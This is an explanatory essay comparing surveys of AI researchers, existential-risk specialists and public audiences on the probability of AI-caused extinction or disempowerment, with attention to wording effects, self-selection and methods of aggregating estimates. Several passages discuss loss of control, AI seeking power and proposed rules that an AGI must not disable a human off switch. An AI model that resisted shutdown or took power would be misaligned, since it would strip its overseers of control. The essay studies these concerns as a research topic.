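Answers to the general question and the one with five outcomes are even less consistent. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. The team chose at random who received the general question, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. The format probably matters, because someone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to consider the other four, while someone asked only about extinction isn't shown any alternatives.

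A 5% answer also does not show what the respondent fears, because the extinction questions count permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability, and that some respondents wrote in other dangers. Headlines that report "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore overstate what respondents said.

Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect of wording in a 2023 study of college graduates. Some participants read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then stated the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than other participants'. Grace doubts that AI researchers who write "5%" also mean something tiny, because a person who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and feels obliged to enter a whole number would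 choose 0% or 1%. She adds that many respondents gave figures much higher than 5%, which are even harder to interpret as tiny. This is a good reason to think the effect is smaller among AI researchers, but her team did not test the "1 in X" format on them in 2023.

In 2023, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, but the median has been 5% in all three published rounds.

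Other surveys of similar groups have produced different figures. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same range of five outcomes, and the 524 who took part gave "extremely bad" a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 17% of 216 computer science professors told the polling firm Generation Lab that they were pessimistic about where AI would end up. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first survey measured a probability, the second a judgement of plausibility and the third a general mood.

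### Forty-seven or a hundred and sixteen

Wording has a greater effect on questions about dates. The team asks half the respondents how many years it will be until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person's answers give three points, to which the team fits a smooth curve that rises from 0% towards 100%. The team then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

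The two halves gave different dates depending on how the question was worded. In 2023, people who named the number of years reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while people who gave probabilities for fixed periods reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. The published date, 2047, combines the two groups, so it partly depends on the decision to give each version to half the respondents.

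The team also asked a separate group about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents nevertheless put the automation of all occupations about seventy years after the automation of all tasks.

| Round | All tasks (HLMI), 50% chance by | All occupations, 50% chance by |
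|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who received the occupations question had just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate may have led them to give later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers no firm explanation, and says that if the two questions refer to the same event, the gap is a framing effect.

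The choice between 2047 and 2116 matters a great deal for judging how urgently AI researchers view the danger. Many respondents will still be working in 2047, and most will have died by 2116. The gap also weakens any argument that relies on only one of the dates. The shift between 2022 and 2023 is better supported, since both dates moved much earlier and the team had not changed either question.

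Respondents were less certain that superintelligence would quickly follow HLMI. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years, up from 50% in 2016. Both 30-year figures are much closer to the estimate of the most-cited scientists in Müller and Bostrom's survey than to that of the AGI conference attendees. The team also asked about recursive self-improvement, describing an argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

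### Alignment and the systems of 2043

Some questions were about why people might lose control of AI, rather than how likely that is. One set began with an argument by Stuart Russell, who warns that with a highly capable AI system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The problem of giving such a system the right goals is usually called the alignment problem. In 2023, 41% of respondents called it a very important problem, and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. While 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

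Those answers are consistent with respondents seeing alignment as a serious problem for later, or with their believing that nobody can make much progress on it until more advanced systems exist. The questionnaire does not distinguish between the two. The share who wanted society to give higher priority to AI safety research more broadly rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The team defined this research to include making systems easier to interpret as well as work on existential risk. Half of the 2023 respondents also saw work on bias listed as an example, which made no difference to their answers.

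The team also asked in 2023 about eleven traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043, with about 650 people answering on each. For ten of them, the median answer was an even chance or better. The exception was "take actions to attain power", the trait most closely tied to the fear of losing control. At most 55% of respondents chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any one trait. In response to a separate question, 61% said it was unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical advanced system's choices.

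Respondents disagreed about whether AI should slow down. Asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. More recently, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures cannot be compared with the 35% who preferred slower progress, because the statement does not ask for a slowdown now and the list does not show how many colleagues read it and declined to sign.

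### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who sat on its 2008–09 panel, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts, and he thought that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully before giving a number. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions ask about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

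Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please the funders, and that much of the money went on paying respondents to reduce bias.

She does not name Dietterich there, but she answers several of the same complaints. Half of the respondents, she writes, answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. Hardly anyone quit when they reached the risk questions, as people might have if they found them offensive or absurd. She accepts that the answers are not reliable forecasts. But governments already rely on guesses about AI when they decide whether to regulate it, and she would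 rather they heard the guesses of people who know the technology. Even rough guesses are also enough to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

The assumption that HLMI will exist does not explain the worrying results, so the evidence favours Grace on this point. Only the question with five outcomes requires the assumption. A researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer the general extinction question with 0%, yet answers to that question were higher on average than answers to the five-outcome question.

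Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to dismiss. Every version of the question mentions extinction, so comparing the versions cannot show what people would have said if nobody had raised the subject. Grace is right that the 5% median is robust across the four questions, but that doesn't show that AI researchers think about extinction much, or that they would mention it if simply asked what worried them.

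### The one thing that worries them most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a University College London (UCL) team ran in June and July 2024. The team identified 165,226 people who had written papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language submitted to a large online repository since 2020. It invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The list is broader than AI Impacts' list of authors from leading venues because it includes people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

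People began 7,595 questionnaires and completed 5,318, and the UCL team analysed 4,260. Two response rates are therefore cited for the survey. The UCL team reports 7.6%, which counts every questionnaire started, while AI Impacts reports 4%, which counts only those analysed. The 4% figure is fairer to compare with the 15% for AI Impacts' own survey, though the large majority of people invited to either survey did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection.

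The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote something. The researchers read a tenth of the answers to draw up categories, revised the list together and then sorted all the answers by hand, assigning up to three categories to each. No worry dominated:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
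| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The often-repeated 3% covers only answers that the researchers categorised as "existential risk". Several other categories cover related fears, so the figure depends on how the researchers divided them. For example, they counted an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as disempowerment, although AI Impacts treats severe and permanent disempowerment as equivalent to extinction. Adding the disempowerment and the alignment and control categories brings the total to at most 8.4%, and including superintelligent AI and unspecified safety fears brings it to at most 12%. The true totals are probably somewhat lower, since one answer could fall into several categories. Even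 on the broadest count, about nine in ten respondents named something else.

The UCL team asked people to choose their greatest worry, while AI Impacts asked how probable one particular outcome was, so the UCL result is compatible with a median of 5%. Suppose a hundred researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to spread false information widely. If each of them worries most about the likelier harm, all hundred will name misinformation and none will name extinction, even though their median probability of extinction is 5%.

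AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in much the same way, worrying most about what people will do with AI. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations both reached 73%. More than half of the people asked thought that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

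A 5% chance that everyone alive will die amounts to about 400 million expected deaths. A researcher who believed in that chance and ranked dangers by expected deaths would surely put extinction first. So either most respondents do not rank their worries this way, or many of them do not believe their 5% as firmly as they believe that misinformation is a problem. Both explanations are plausible, since people commonly worry more about near and familiar harms than about remote ones, and a number given in a 16-minute questionnaire may not reflect a settled belief. Neither survey asked the same people for both a probability and their greatest worry in their own words, which would help to separate the two explanations.

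In the UCL survey, about 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the team did not define the term. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), less likely to name hype (2% against 10%), and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Belief in very powerful AI thus goes with both more hope and more fear, at least across the group as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a similar finding by Bao and colleagues, who surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% of them as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits.

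### Reading concern into other answers

The UCL team went further in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's summary for a wider audience, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey cannot support that answer, because researchers who did not put existential risk first, as few did, could still be concerned about it. The paper's conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence is similarly unsupported, since half of them considered AGI inevitable.

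Etzioni made a similar mistake in 2016, when he took the AAAI fellows' distant dates for superintelligence as evidence that few experts saw it as a threat. AI Impacts' later results support Dafoe and Russell's objection that a question about timing does not measure concern. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years closer, yet the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell by five percentage points. Between 2016 and 2022, the date hardly changed, but the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved, from 20% to 10%.

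A more recent AAAI survey can be misread in the same way. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of 475 AAAI members said in 2025 that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who holds this view may still expect a different method to produce AGI within twenty years, and may fear the result. The members also had to choose between designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and pursuing AGI directly, and 77% chose the first. A researcher who gives extinction a 50% chance could choose that option, and so could one who thinks AGI is impossible and the subject a distraction.

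## What futurists and existential-risk specialists say

Specialists in existential risk have given median estimates of catastrophe from 5% to 30%, depending on the question and who was asked. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported an early poll at a conference in Oxford. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed people working on long-term AI risk, and another team released a similar survey soon afterwards. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in the field, asked their guests some of the same questions.

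| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Not reported | Superintelligent AI kills everyone before 2100 | 5% | Not reported |
| Bensinger, 2021, first question | 44 | Future drastically worse because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021, second question | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI did not do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
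| Second survey of AI risk researchers | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The difference between 5% in 2008 and 25% in 2026 is weak evidence that specialists became more worried. The Oxford question covered only extinction, while the summit question also covered permanent disempowerment, which at least one respondent thought was more likely. The summit question did not mention AI, so its 25% includes other causes such as nuclear war, although most of the published comments are about AI.

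### The Oxford conference, 2008

The people at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in July 2008 were mainly academics who studied one kind of disaster or another. They filled in an informal questionnaire with their best guesses of the chance that various causes would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone, before 2100. These were some of the medians:

| Cause | 1 million dead | 1 billion dead | Extinction |
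|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

AI is the only cause for which the median estimates of its killing a billion people and of its killing everyone are equal, at 5%. The median for a natural pandemic killing a billion people was also 5%, but the median for one killing everyone was a hundred times lower. Respondents seem to have expected that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. The medians can only suggest this, because they come from separate questions and don't show how each person answered both.

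The median for extinction from all causes was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised caution with all these figures. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they did not report how many people replied. Some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding technologies such as AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people developed them first.

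The Oxford participants' 5% figure for AI matches the median that AI researchers gave in later surveys, so people who study catastrophes do not always give higher estimates than AI researchers. But the AI researchers' figure also covers disempowerment, and the Oxford participants might have given a higher one if their question had included it.

### Two surveys of AI risk researchers

Bensinger wrote to about 117 people in May 2021, and 44 replied. They included staff of MIRI, OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the funder Open Philanthropy. Many did technical research, so they were technologists as much as futurists.

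Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. Neither question mentioned extinction, so a future in which everyone is alive and well could count if it fell far enough short of what was possible. One respondent said that their answer was a compromise between a good but disappointing future and the destruction of the world. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential as an existential catastrophe, but others took "drastically" to mean the loss of most of it.

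The replies that Bensinger quoted range from 2% to 98%, and they varied greatly by employer. On the second question, the mean answer was 80% among the five people who listed MIRI as their affiliation and about 21% among those from OpenAI. Without the five MIRI respondents, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%. The 17 people who named no employer may also have included MIRI staff.

Bensinger had expected more concern than this, predicting in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk in the first question above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did so. They were 10 of the 15 who did technical work and one of the four who worked only on strategy. This weakly suggests that the more technical people were more worried, the reverse of what one would expect from the contrast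 between technologists and futurists, but four people are too few to rely on. Several strategy researchers also answered almost exactly 10%, so a slightly different threshold would have changed the count.

The second survey reached many of the same organisations, along with several others that study AI policy and catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophe was broader in one respect, since it included deliberate misuse of AI. That should have made its figures higher than Bensinger's, but the median was only 10%. Part of the explanation may be that just one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. The format may also have lowered the figures, because respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer look more normal. Bensinger's respondents could type any number, though he acknowledged that knowing his own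 high estimate might have influenced some of them.

Bensinger also suspected that people understate their fears in public to avoid sounding alarmist, which would explain why his anonymised results exceeded most published estimates. A commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had still produced lower figures. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, so a twofold or threefold difference between surveys of safety researchers does not necessarily mean that the researchers disagree.

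### The Summit on Existential Security, 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the summit, invites people it regards as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk. The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. Half of them put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 between 14% and 50%, and nine put it at 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median answer among AI researchers.

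Several respondents explained what they were counting. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which need not make the future bad. Another would not count a world run by AIs as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it. So two people could expect the same future but give very different percentages.

Respondents also expected AGI soon, with a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected it earlier tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in dates would account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates, so most of the disagreement must be about something else, such as how hard the systems will be to align.

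The attendees gave rogue AI less priority for extra effort than their percentages might suggest. When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 chose scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. Only 15% named technical safety research among the three areas most in need of significantly more resources, and it ranked tenth of fourteen. These answers are about where to add effort, so someone who gave them could still think misaligned AI is the greatest danger but believe that other dangers are more neglected.

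#### The objection that the poll echoes its hosts

When the results appeared online, a critic from within the field said such a poll could create the appearance of agreement if organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and then announced that the field's leaders agreed. Many attendees read memos that argued for more attention to human takeovers, the priority that came top in the survey. The critic guessed that the circle invited to the summit accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

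One of the people behind the survey accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people who are concerned about it, but thought the critic overstated the memos' influence. The organisers highlighted some memos at first, then ranked them by attendees' votes, and memos on human takeover were popular. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. The same person thought the survey's main lesson was how widely the leaders disagreed.

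The reply is reasonable with regard to the memos. People who work on existential risk have usually estimated it long before they receive a reading list, though the list may have affected their views on priorities. Comparing early responses with late ones would help show whether it did, but the published results don't separate them.

The reply is a much weaker answer to the complaint about invitations. Other commenters thought the summit might have missed some groups, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. One attendee thought about half of the groups on the list were decently represented. Another commenter said that people who expect AGI to be far away seldom become leaders in AI safety, and that people who worry about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would not attend. Inviting more campaigners would probably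 have raised the median, while inviting more ethicists and academics would probably have lowered it. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to the views of everyone who studies AI risk, and it is unclear whether it is too high or too low.

### An audience that chose to come

The Harvard audience survey of March 2026 gives some idea of how much self-selection can affect a survey's results. Its median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. Most respondents were not specialists of any kind and had come to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, speak about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was 50.5%.

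Self-selection does not explain the whole gap between the audience and the AI researchers. The Harvard question also assumed unimpeded development and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced a great deal since the researchers answered in 2023. A different question avoids the first two problems. Three polls asked, in identical words, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The polls' different dates may explain some of this difference, but hardly all of it.

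Audience members who had read only a little about the subject arrived with roughly the same estimates of the risk as those who had read a great deal. Whatever led people to attend the talk was associated with high estimates.

The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed the survey both before and afterwards. The median moved up a whole band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but this exaggerates the change. The mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. Newcomers moved most:

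| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, so the group's apparent reversal could easily be due to chance. Respondents also became somewhat more confident in their answers, and agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

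Soares and Kestin wrote up the results themselves, and they concede that attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The survey also did not follow up with attendees, so the change may have faded within days. Even taken at face value, the six-point change is small compared with the 34-point gap between this audience's mean and AI researchers' mean before anyone spoke.

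### Foresight professionals and the optimists

Surveys of existential-risk specialists leave out most people who call themselves futurists. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers with more than 70 groups around the world, has tried to bring them into the debate about AGI. It asked how to govern the transition to AGI, not how likely catastrophe is. Its *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) describes superintelligence as AGI that has already escaped human understanding and control. Taken literally, that definition rules out a controllable superintelligence, but several contributors discussed how to control or align superintelligence.

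The project's first phase gathered the views of 55 "AGI experts and thought leaders" on 22 questions. Staff interviewed some people, received written answers from others, and collected the rest from online statements. A foresight network's announcement of *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025) advertises input from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates (SAFN, *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025), but the project lists Altman's views as coming "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". Many of the 55 were prominent AI researchers, and nobody counted how many held each opinion. The collection is not a survey in the usual sense, but it is useful for its arguments, including those of futurists who welcome superintelligence.

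Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts the singularity and works on machine learning at Google, expected alignment to be very hard but thought AI could help. People could use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, then use those to help align still stronger ones. Competing systems could also expose flaws in each other's arguments, so that people could judge questions too complex to work through unaided. Kurzweil still wanted strong international norms for safe deployment.

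Ben Goertzel, who heads the AI network SingularityNET and has organised surveys of AGI researchers, was more optimistic about the technology and less optimistic about governments. He argued that alignment had already been achieved in theory, because language models almost always give a good answer when asked what a thoughtful, benevolent person would do. He thought the hard part would be persuading companies and states to use AI for good when their main concern is their own dominance. He therefore wanted decentralised AI that no government or corporation owned, and hoped that systems used early on to teach and care for people would become benevolent.

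Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, one of the most pessimistic contributors, agreed with part of this. He expected a superintelligence to know exactly what people want, and wrote that the "entire difficulty" is getting it to care. Goertzel's example doesn't address this difficulty, since a system can describe good conduct without any motive to follow it. They disagree about whether good values can be built into a system, or taught to it by experience. Yudkowsky had worked on this for ten years, did not know how to do it, and thought development should stop.

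The contributors also disagreed about whether regulation was worth its drawbacks. David Kelley of AGI Lab, a developer, wanted no regulation and opposed fail-safe mechanisms, which he associated with enslaving the machines. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of two organisations concerned with existential risk, wanted a six-month pause and a limit on the computing power used for systems whose workings nobody understands. An anonymous specialist formerly at the OECD would have supported even invading a country to stop it from building a superintelligence. Goertzel thought that global control of AGI would require "1984-style" enforcement and took this as a reason to reject it. The former OECD specialist had a similar picture of what strict control might involve, but thought that even a surveillance dictatorship was arguably better than extinction.

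#### The Delphi study

The second phase, which produced numerical results, was the Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), an online study that ran for six weeks at the end of 2023. It had no fixed rounds, so participants could revise their answers at any time. The study invited anyone "studying or working on" the subject, and the project's groups recruited people through their own contacts. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. They included staff of futures institutes in Finland, Iceland and Italy, along with lawyers, consultants, computer scientists and two science-fiction writers.

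The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) gives the share of participants who rated each proposed rule 9 or 10 out of 10. Support was strongest for keeping the power to intervene:

- 75% gave a top rating to a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off switch or prevent human intervention.
- 70% did so for giving people and automatic systems the ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules.
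- 57% did so for making developers prove that a system is safe before it receives a licence.
- 41% did so for requiring human supervision when a system improves or copies itself.
- 29% did so for continuous auditing by software built into every AGI.

These ratings show what participants wanted, not what they thought would work. Some who commented on the off switch warned that turning off an AGI could be destructive or that attackers could exploit the switch, and one thought that people would be unable to control AGI. Others doubted that anyone could prove a system safe. That 60% gave Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics the top rating suggests that not everyone had examined the proposals closely. One participant pointed out that Asimov's own stories repeatedly show the laws failing.

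Participants did not agree on who should enforce the rules. They rated five models of global governance, and the share who expected each to be highly effective ranged only from 41% to 51%. Eighty-five people gave high ratings to a United Nations agency working with existing international bodies, and 84 did so for a decentralised AGI that nobody owns, which is close to what Goertzel had proposed. The most divisive idea was to put the most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised computing centres, which 75 people expected to be highly effective and 64 expected to have little effect.

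## Comparing probabilities given by different groups

The median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years, and the median guest at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a 25% chance of such an outcome before 2100. This does not necessarily mean that the guests are five times as worried, because two estimates are comparable only if they are the same kind of average, cover the same period, and refer to the same event under the same assumptions. Arithmetic can roughly correct for different averages and periods, but it cannot convert an estimate for disempowerment into one for extinction.

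### Four summaries of the same ten answers

Suppose ten people give these probabilities of catastrophe: 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is 183.2 ÷ 10, or 18.3%. Four of the ten people, or 40%, gave a probability of at least 10%.

A fourth summary, the geometric mean of odds, starts by turning each probability *p* into odds, *o* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A probability of 20%, for example, becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The *n* odds are then multiplied together, and the *n*th root of the product is converted back into a probability:

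G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = G ÷ (1 + G)

For the ten answers, G is 0.0519 and the pooled probability is 4.9%. The four summaries react very differently when one person gives a more extreme answer:

| Summary | Original answers | 90% becomes 99% | One 0.1% becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 18.3% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
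| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

The median describes the typical respondent, and one extreme answer or typing error can barely change it. But it can hide an alarmed minority, since it would still be 5% if the four most worried respondents all answered 99%.

The mean does reflect that minority. In the example, almost half of the mean comes from the person who answered 90%. This is a fault if that person was careless, but not if any of the ten might be right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%, but if each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability is the ordinary average, 5.5%. The mean also suits decisions that weigh the stakes, because expected deaths rise in proportion to probability.

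Changing an answer from 0.1% to 1% can shift the geometric mean of odds substantially while barely changing the arithmetic mean of probabilities. The geometric mean of odds also gives consistent results whether people estimate the chance of an event or the chance of its opposite. In an example from *Aggregating forecasts*, Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%. Pooling their odds gives a 95.2% chance of rain and a 4.8% chance of dry weather. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities would give 89.0% and 4.5%, which do not add up to 100%. A weakness of pooling odds is that the result is sensitive to tiny answers. A single reply of 0% makes the whole result zero, so analysts have to decide what a zero means before they can use the method.

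The share of respondents who give at least a certain probability is easy to understand, but it depends on the threshold chosen. It can also show that a large change in the median may reflect only a small change in opinion. AI Impacts posted the 2024 round of its survey in September 2026, and the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of the 1,580 respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The median for that question must therefore be at least 10%, up from 5% on the general question in 2023. But the share was already 47% in 2023, so opinion may have moved only a little.

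The gap between AI researchers and the summit's guests also depends on the summary statistic. Their medians differ by a factor of five, while their means, 14.4% and 34%, differ by a factor of about 2.4. Comparisons should use the same statistic for both groups, and preferably consider every answer. Bates likewise argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution.

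### Converting between time horizons

If a catastrophe has probability *p* over *t* years and the danger stays constant, its probability over *T* years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(T ÷ t)

Take a 10% chance per decade. Humanity then has a 90% chance of getting through each decade, and about 7.4 decades remain until the end of 2100:

1 − 0.9^7.4 = 1 − 0.459 = 54%

Multiplying 10% by 7.4 would give 74%, which is too high because it counts later catastrophes in futures where one has already happened. The same formula converts a 25% chance by 2100 to about 3.8% per decade, well below 10% per decade.

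Time horizons are easy to confuse, and some estimates have none. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes this correctly but restates it as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". At a constant rate, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the decade, so the error roughly doubles the estimate. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the risk of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three without giving dates. Pinker nevertheless compares this with Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

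The difference in time horizons has little effect on the comparison between the researchers and the summit's guests. Assuming a constant annual risk, the researchers' median of 5% over 100 years becomes about 3.9% by 2100, which slightly widens the gap between the two groups. A median can be converted directly because the conversion keeps the answers in the same order, but a mean has to be recalculated from the individual answers.

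A constant rate is doubtful, however, because most people who fear superintelligence expect the danger to be concentrated around the time someone builds it. If that goes well, the danger may fall sharply. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Interpolating between those dates gives a chance of about 55% by late 2036. Suppose someone with the same timeline puts the risk of catastrophe over the next decade at 10%, and thinks any catastrophe would come soon after AGI and be equally likely whenever AGI arrives. The risk given AGI is then 10% ÷ 0.55, or 18%. Even if AGI is certain to arrive by 2100, the total risk for the century is 18%, a third of the 54% that a constant rate implies.

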